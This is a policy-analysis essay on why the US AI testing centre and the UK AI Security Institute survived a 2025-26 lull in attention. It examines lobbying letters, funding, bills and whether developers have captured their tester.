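The summit series might still be useful for safety. Governments that want to discuss agent incidents in 2027 already have a date, a venue and a list of people to invite, which would have taken months to arrange from nothing. The most promising course for Geneva is probably to do what the Seoul ministers did, and combine a broad programme with a separate, specific text on severe risks that willing governments can sign. The Swiss organisers could add such a text without changing their theme, but someone would have to ask for it, and no government has publicly made it a condition of attending.

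## Who defends these institutions, and whether that explains their survival

Few organisations would lose much if the summits ended, so few campaign to keep them. The testing institutes have many more supporters. The US centre's supporters are easier to trace, because people lobbying Congress or a cabinet secretary tend to publish their letters. British ministers could keep the UK institute without asking Parliament, and its supporters have left far fewer records.

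### The letters of 2024

In April 2024, when the US centre was five months old, the Federation of American Scientists (2024) and four other groups sent Congress a letter asking it to fund NIST's request for AI work in full. More than 80 organisations, companies and universities signed the letter.

That October, a second letter asked Congress to give the centre a more lasting basis by authorising it in law before the end of the year. ITI, a trade body for large technology companies, and ARI, an advocacy group, headed the list of 66 signatories (ITI and ARI, 2024). The others included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, several chip makers, Lockheed Martin, the National Retail Federation and FAR AI, a research group that tests models. Elon Musk's xAI did not sign. The signatories argued mainly from competition, warning that other countries might "write the rules" for AI if the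 United States had no institute of its own.

Committees in both chambers had already approved suitable bills, each with sponsors from both parties. *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (House Science Committee Republicans, 2024) lists 11 endorsers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

Congress passed neither bill, and the centre's appropriation stayed at $10 million. The widest coalition the centre has ever had failed on both requests, in a year when legislators were still becoming more interested in AI. Signing requires almost nothing of a company, so a long list of signatories doesn't show that any of them would use up political favours for a small testing office.

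### The defence during the lull

The centre needed help more urgently in February 2025. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people, including 74 postdoctoral researchers and most of its chip programme's staff, and that the cuts would gut the centre.

Two developers defended the centre in submissions for the White House's AI Action Plan. Anthropic (2025) urged officials on 6 March to "preserve the AI Safety Institute" and build on its testing agreements with companies. In support, it said that its own model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had become better at some steps in making a biological weapon, and that voluntary exercises with the American and British institutes had helped confirm this. A week later Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, suggested "reimagining" the centre as a single "front door" to the government for AI companies.

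A group of start-up founders and investors also defended the centre by name. The AI Innovators Alliance (2025) told the commerce secretary and the White House's AI adviser that the United States should lead in testing advanced models, as it led in building them. Two signatories ran or helped run companies that sell AI audits or compliance software, BABL AI and Trustible.

The larger trade bodies were more careful. i2Coalition's *Advancing American AI Leadership* (2025), signed by eight groups including the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) and TechNet, warned against "downsizing NIST" but never mentioned the centre. It also accepted that priorities had to move towards security. Axios' *Science and tech agency cuts spark industry pushback* (2025) presents this as the technology industry defending government science in general, which is a fair description.

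Most of the legislators who protested were also defending NIST as a whole. House Science Committee Democrats (2025) objected to cuts in its core functions. The Oregon congressional delegation (2025) wrote on behalf of the state's manufacturers, who use NIST's services and support more than 175,000 jobs. In April, McClain Delaney, Lofgren and Neguse (2025) led 19 other House Democrats in a letter opposing the dismissals. McClain Delaney and Neguse represent the districts with NIST's two campuses, so they would have had reason to write even if NIST had never worked on AI.

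Support continued after the immediate danger had passed. In October 2025, Lehane (2025) asked the White House to give the centre all the staff and technical resources it needed. In February 2026, Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell reintroduced their 2024 bill with backing from SIIA, ARI and three other groups. SIIA complained in *Future of AI Innovation* (2026), from Senator Young's office, that the UK institute had ten times the centre's staff and money.

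### New demands after April 2026

The first letter after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview reads much like the earlier ones. On 21 April ARI and 25 other organisations asked House appropriators for more money for NIST and the centre. They did not mention Mythos or any incident. No legislator or leading developer signed. Eleven of the 26 organisations had also signed the October 2024 letter.

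Other supporters soon asked for specific and much larger sums. In May the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that doing all the tasks the Action Plan had given the centre would cost at least $84 million a year, and that a bare version would cost $26 million. In June OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress for more money for the centre's testing, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026).

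Republicans also defended the centre. Brian Babin, who chairs the House Science Committee, said in a statement published by the committee's Republicans that even Obernolte's $100 million might be too low. But the committee was more willing to add to the centre's work than to its funding. According to the committee's record, members voted by voice to have the centre study how far AI systems are automating AI research. Obernolte withdrew both his funding amendment and another for more technical experts.

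techUK lobbied for more money for the UK institute before the October Budget. It had its own interest in the wider subject because it is a partner in the government's plan for private AI assurance. It noted that the plan still had no dedicated funding.

Security agencies have supported the institutes more quietly. Transformer reports that a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became the UK institute's interim director in September 2025. The National Security Agency helped the US centre write its guidance on agent incidents in 2026. An agency that depends on an institute's testers has a reason to defend the institute, but it would do so in private, and it might also hire the testers itself.

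### Which defenders the institutions created

Strictly defined, policy feedback requires defenders that the institution created. Most of these groups are older than the institutes or had reasons to support them from the start.

| Group | Older than the institutes? | What the institutes gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Yes | Expert tests, testing agreements, a contact in government |
| Trade bodies | Yes | Places in NIST's consortium; a voice in standards |
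| Sympathetic legislators | Yes | A bill to sponsor |
| Security agencies | Yes | Technical partners |
| Policy institutes | Mostly | An office to campaign for |
| Independent evaluators | Mostly | Shared methods and some research money |
| Institute staff and grant recipients | No, in those roles | Jobs and grants |

Only the last row is policy feedback in the strict sense, and it is politically weak. Civil servants can't campaign for their own budget in public, although the UK institute came close to reminding Prime Minister Andy Burnham why he needed it in its letter to him. The researchers it funds could speak more freely, but the first round had only 60 projects, and there was no sign that the researchers had organised.

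The AI Innovators Alliance looks like a stronger candidate because it formed after the US centre opened, but ARI, an existing advocacy group, had recruited its signatories for a cause ARI already had. MacKenzie calls the Alliance a "new coalition" in *AI Innovators Alliance Calls on Trump to Support AISI, NIST*, although the announcement came from ARI and ARI's executive director was the first to sign the letter. The founders also wanted public computing resources and more technical talent in government.

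Feedback can also change what existing groups want. Anthropic pointed to its testing agreement when it asked the White House to keep the centre, and SIIA mentioned its place in the consortium, so the centre had plausibly given both something to lose. However, Anthropic and OpenAI signed their first agreements with the centre at the end of August 2024 and were listed as endorsers of the House bill within two weeks. Testing had barely begun by then, so it can't have won their support. The agreements may have strengthened that support later, once there were results to protect.

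Policy institutes can survive a lull in political attention because they rely mostly on donations, not on the government they lobby. But donors lose interest too. The Center for AI Policy signed the October 2024 letter and the trade bodies' March 2025 letter, then ran out of money and closed that year.

### A timing test

If the institutions survived because people defended them, those defenders should have acted and won between February 2025 and March 2026, when officials were paying little attention to safety. If the institutions survived because of renewed alarm, the support should mostly date from April 2026 or later.

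| Date | What supporters did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| **Before the lull** | | |
| April 2024 | Over 80 organisations asked for full funding | Centre stayed at $10 million |
| October 2024 | 66 organisations asked for a statute | No law |
| **During the lull** | | |
| March and April 2025 | Developers, trade bodies, start-ups and Democrats opposed cuts | Centre stayed open and received new tasks |
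| October 2025 | OpenAI asked for full resources | Centre stayed at $10 million |
| January 2026 | Congress rejected cuts to NIST | NIST's budget rose slightly |
| February 2026 | Five groups backed the Senate bill | No law by November |
| **After the alarm returned** | | |
| April 2026 | 26 organisations asked for more money | No visible increase by November |
| June 2026 | Altman and several legislators asked for more money | Committee approved $20 million a year, but no law by November |
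| October 2026 | techUK's request for the UK institute came before ministers | £120 million more |

Many groups defended the US centre a year before alarm returned, so alarm can't explain their support. In 2026, the main change was how much money they asked for. Before Mythos, the administration's budget request for fiscal 2027 proposed $27 million for the centre, according to IFP. Within three months, supporters were talking about $84 million or $100 million.

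Some of the actions fit both accounts. The April 2026 letter would probably have been sent without the Mythos announcement two weeks earlier, because appropriators work to a yearly calendar and the 2024 letter went out in the same week of April. The British increase is just as ambiguous, since techUK had asked for it and ministers were alarmed. The £240 million agreed in June 2025 is a better British test. There seems to have been no public campaign for it, so its defenders were probably inside the government.

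It is harder to tell whether the defenders caused the results in the right-hand column. In early March 2025 NIST dismissed 73 probationary staff, far fewer than the 497 in the February reports. The trade bodies' letter came the following week, too late to have reduced the number. Private lobbying might have reduced it, but a court order is at least as likely an explanation. A federal judge had told the government to withdraw its instruction to dismiss probationary staff, and the National Science Foundation had taken back about half of those it had fired.

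The best evidence that defenders mattered is the centre's new mandate, which gave the administration its own reasons to keep the centre. In March OpenAI had proposed an office that would be AI companies' main point of contact with the government, check foreign models for back doors and coordinate voluntary security standards. The tasks that the Commerce Department announced for the centre in June included all three. Anthropic claimed in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that many of the plan's recommendations reflected the company's submission.

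A company has reason to exaggerate its influence on a government plan. The release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 had also made officials worry about Chinese models without any lobbying. And OpenAI did not get what it wanted most, relief from state AI laws. The Senate rejected a ban on such laws the same month the plan came out.

Congress's rejection of the proposed cuts to NIST was a clear victory during the lull, but hardly one for AI testing. The administration wanted to cut NIST's budget by $325 million, and a House subcommittee voted instead to add nearly $123 million, MeriTalk reported. *U.S. Science Leadership Survives Existential Threat From Trump Budget* (2026), from Senator Cantwell's office, describes a campaign for NASA and the National Science Foundation as much as for NIST. Zhang's *Multiple science agencies escape Trump's proposed cuts* (2026) reports that the final law also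 gave the Energy Department's science office a slight increase and kept funding for the weather and oceans agency roughly level. Belonging to a much older agency with supporters in manufacturing, universities and two congressional districts protected the centre, but the centre received none of the extra money.

The centre's survival is by itself only weak evidence that its defenders were effective, even if the plans of February 2025 were a real attack on it. Suppose, as a guess, that the plans gave it a 50% chance of closing without effective defenders and a 20% chance with them. It would then be only 1.6 times as likely to survive with effective defenders as without them (0.8/0.5).

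### More capable models and a cheap target

The centre may have survived because its work became more useful. As models improved at hacking and biology, any government would have wanted people who could measure those abilities, even without lobbying. Anthropic was already making this argument during the lull, and the administration requested $27 million before Mythos. Usefulness also explains why testing offices did better in 2025 than the summits' safety agenda, since improving models gave the offices more to do.

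However, models improved every year from 2024 to 2026 while the centre's appropriation did not change. The administration could have given the centre more money without waiting for Congress. IFP estimates that about 70 per cent of a $1.1 billion NIST account is flexible, so officials could have doubled the centre's appropriation with 1.3 per cent of the flexible part. Instead, they borrowed $10 million over two years. In 2026, when the models were most capable, the centre lost two directors and had little say in the main decisions. Better models made testing more valuable, but they didn't ensure that the centre would control the testing or get credit for it.

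The effect of usefulness is also hard to separate from the effect of lobbying, because usefulness is one of the reasons people lobby. A bank that fears AI-driven hacking and a senator who wants to prevent it are both responding to what models can do.

Another possibility is that the centre was too small to be worth attacking. Closing a centre with a budget of $10 million a year would save almost nothing, and a minister would still have to deal with letters objecting to the closure. This fits the summer of 2026, when Transformer found that the centre was not under threat, but it explains 2025 poorly, because the administration was prepared to dismiss dozens of postdoctoral researchers that year. Low cost had also failed to save the Office of Technology Assessment.

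The UK institute also fits this explanation poorly. It had far more money than the US centre, yet no minister is known to have tried to close it, probably because the parties agreed about it. In the United States, low cost and being part of NIST may together have protected the centre, because it was a small item in a budget that Congress wanted to defend as a whole.

The new mandate and NIST's protection are the best supported of these explanations for how the American institute survived the lull in political attention. Developers probably helped bring about the mandate, while the protection came from NIST's older supporters. Renewed alarm came too late to explain either the mandate or the protection, but it accounts for much of the money and legislation that followed.

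### Whether the companies have captured their tester

Developers may also have a self-interested reason to support a government tester that can't delay a release or fine them, since they can cite its tests when legislators ask who is checking their models. If such companies are an institute's main defenders, it may survive because it doesn't constrain them.

OpenAI's submissions give this objection some support. The partnership Lehane proposed in March 2025 was to be "purely voluntary", and companies that joined would get legal protection, including relief from state laws on the security of advanced models. He repeated the offer in October and asked for sensitive technical data to be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. Altman, on the visit to Washington when he asked for more testing money, also argued against making developers get government approval before a release. Reuters noted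 that federal requirements could reduce the industry's profits, and that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public.

The two House bills of June 2026 are further evidence of this. The large draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan combined money for the centre with duties for developers. ArcaMax quotes a critic who objected to its "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing requirements, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that Republicans warned that regulation could undermine innovation. That draft stalled, though mostly over state laws. The separate bill for the centre, which would place no duties on developers, got through committee easily. House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9363, AI Security and Innovation Act* lists only ITI and the non-profit SeedAI as endorsers. No developer is listed under its own name, though ITI may represent several.

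Future funding could make the problem worse. IFP supports a bill to create a foundation through which companies and philanthropists could pay for some of NIST's projects, including fellowships and partnerships at the centre. That could help the centre recruit, but unless the foundation barred developers from giving, companies whose models the centre tests would fund part of its programme.

The reply to the capture objection is that testers would know much less without the companies' cooperation. Only the developer can supply an unreleased model or a version with its safeguards reduced. Its engineers can also explain odd results and fix flaws before anyone exploits them. In 2025 the US centre found weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation*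 presents this kind of collaboration as a task from the president's Action Plan.

Secrecy can also be justified. A company would be foolish to report an unrepaired flaw to an office that might have to release the details to anyone who asked. An exemption from disclosure that ended once the company had fixed the flaw would protect users without hiding the finding permanently.

Recruitment creates a similar dilemma. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wants experts to join the centre for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop. People from the leading companies know the models best, but those who hope to return may be reluctant to embarrass a future employer.

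Companies do not all want the same thing from a tester. In its submission asking the White House to save the centre, Anthropic said developers "should be required" to test their systems if evidence showed critical risks to national security. It wanted the government to first build the capacity to judge that evidence. A company that only wanted a harmless tester would have had no reason to add this. The UK institute also relies on voluntary access, and it has still published serious failures in the models of companies that grant that access.

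Both accounts predict that developers will support a voluntary institute, so their support can't decide between them. Other evidence could.

| What to check | If companies have captured the institute | If cooperation is the price of access | Record by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to proposed new powers | They back the budget and fight every power | They accept some duties | Altman opposed approval before release; Anthropic accepted compulsory tests under a condition |
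| Effect of a bad result | The release goes ahead unchanged | The company repairs the flaw or delays | Several known repairs; few public results on American models from the US centre |
| Response to a damaging report | The company reduces access, or later reports become milder | Access continues | British access lapsed and returned, apparently because of the White House |
| Control over publication | The company decides | The institute decides, after time for repairs | White House officials halted American reports; the House draft would require company consent |

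The halt to the US centre's reports is weaker evidence of capture by companies than it first appears, because officials ordered it and no developer is known to have asked for it. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) recounts that members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. By November they still had no result. Political control could stop the reports just as control by companies could. Letting the centre publish and seeing who objected would be the way to tell which was responsible.

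Europe may soon provide the most useful comparison between mandatory and voluntary access. Since August 2026 the EU's AI Office has had the legal power to demand access to the same models that British and American staff test by agreement. If it finds serious problems that the voluntary testers missed or did not disclose, cooperation will look like a poor choice. If companies give it only the minimum access, late and without their engineers' help, while the UK institute keeps finding more problems, the case for voluntary access will be much stronger.
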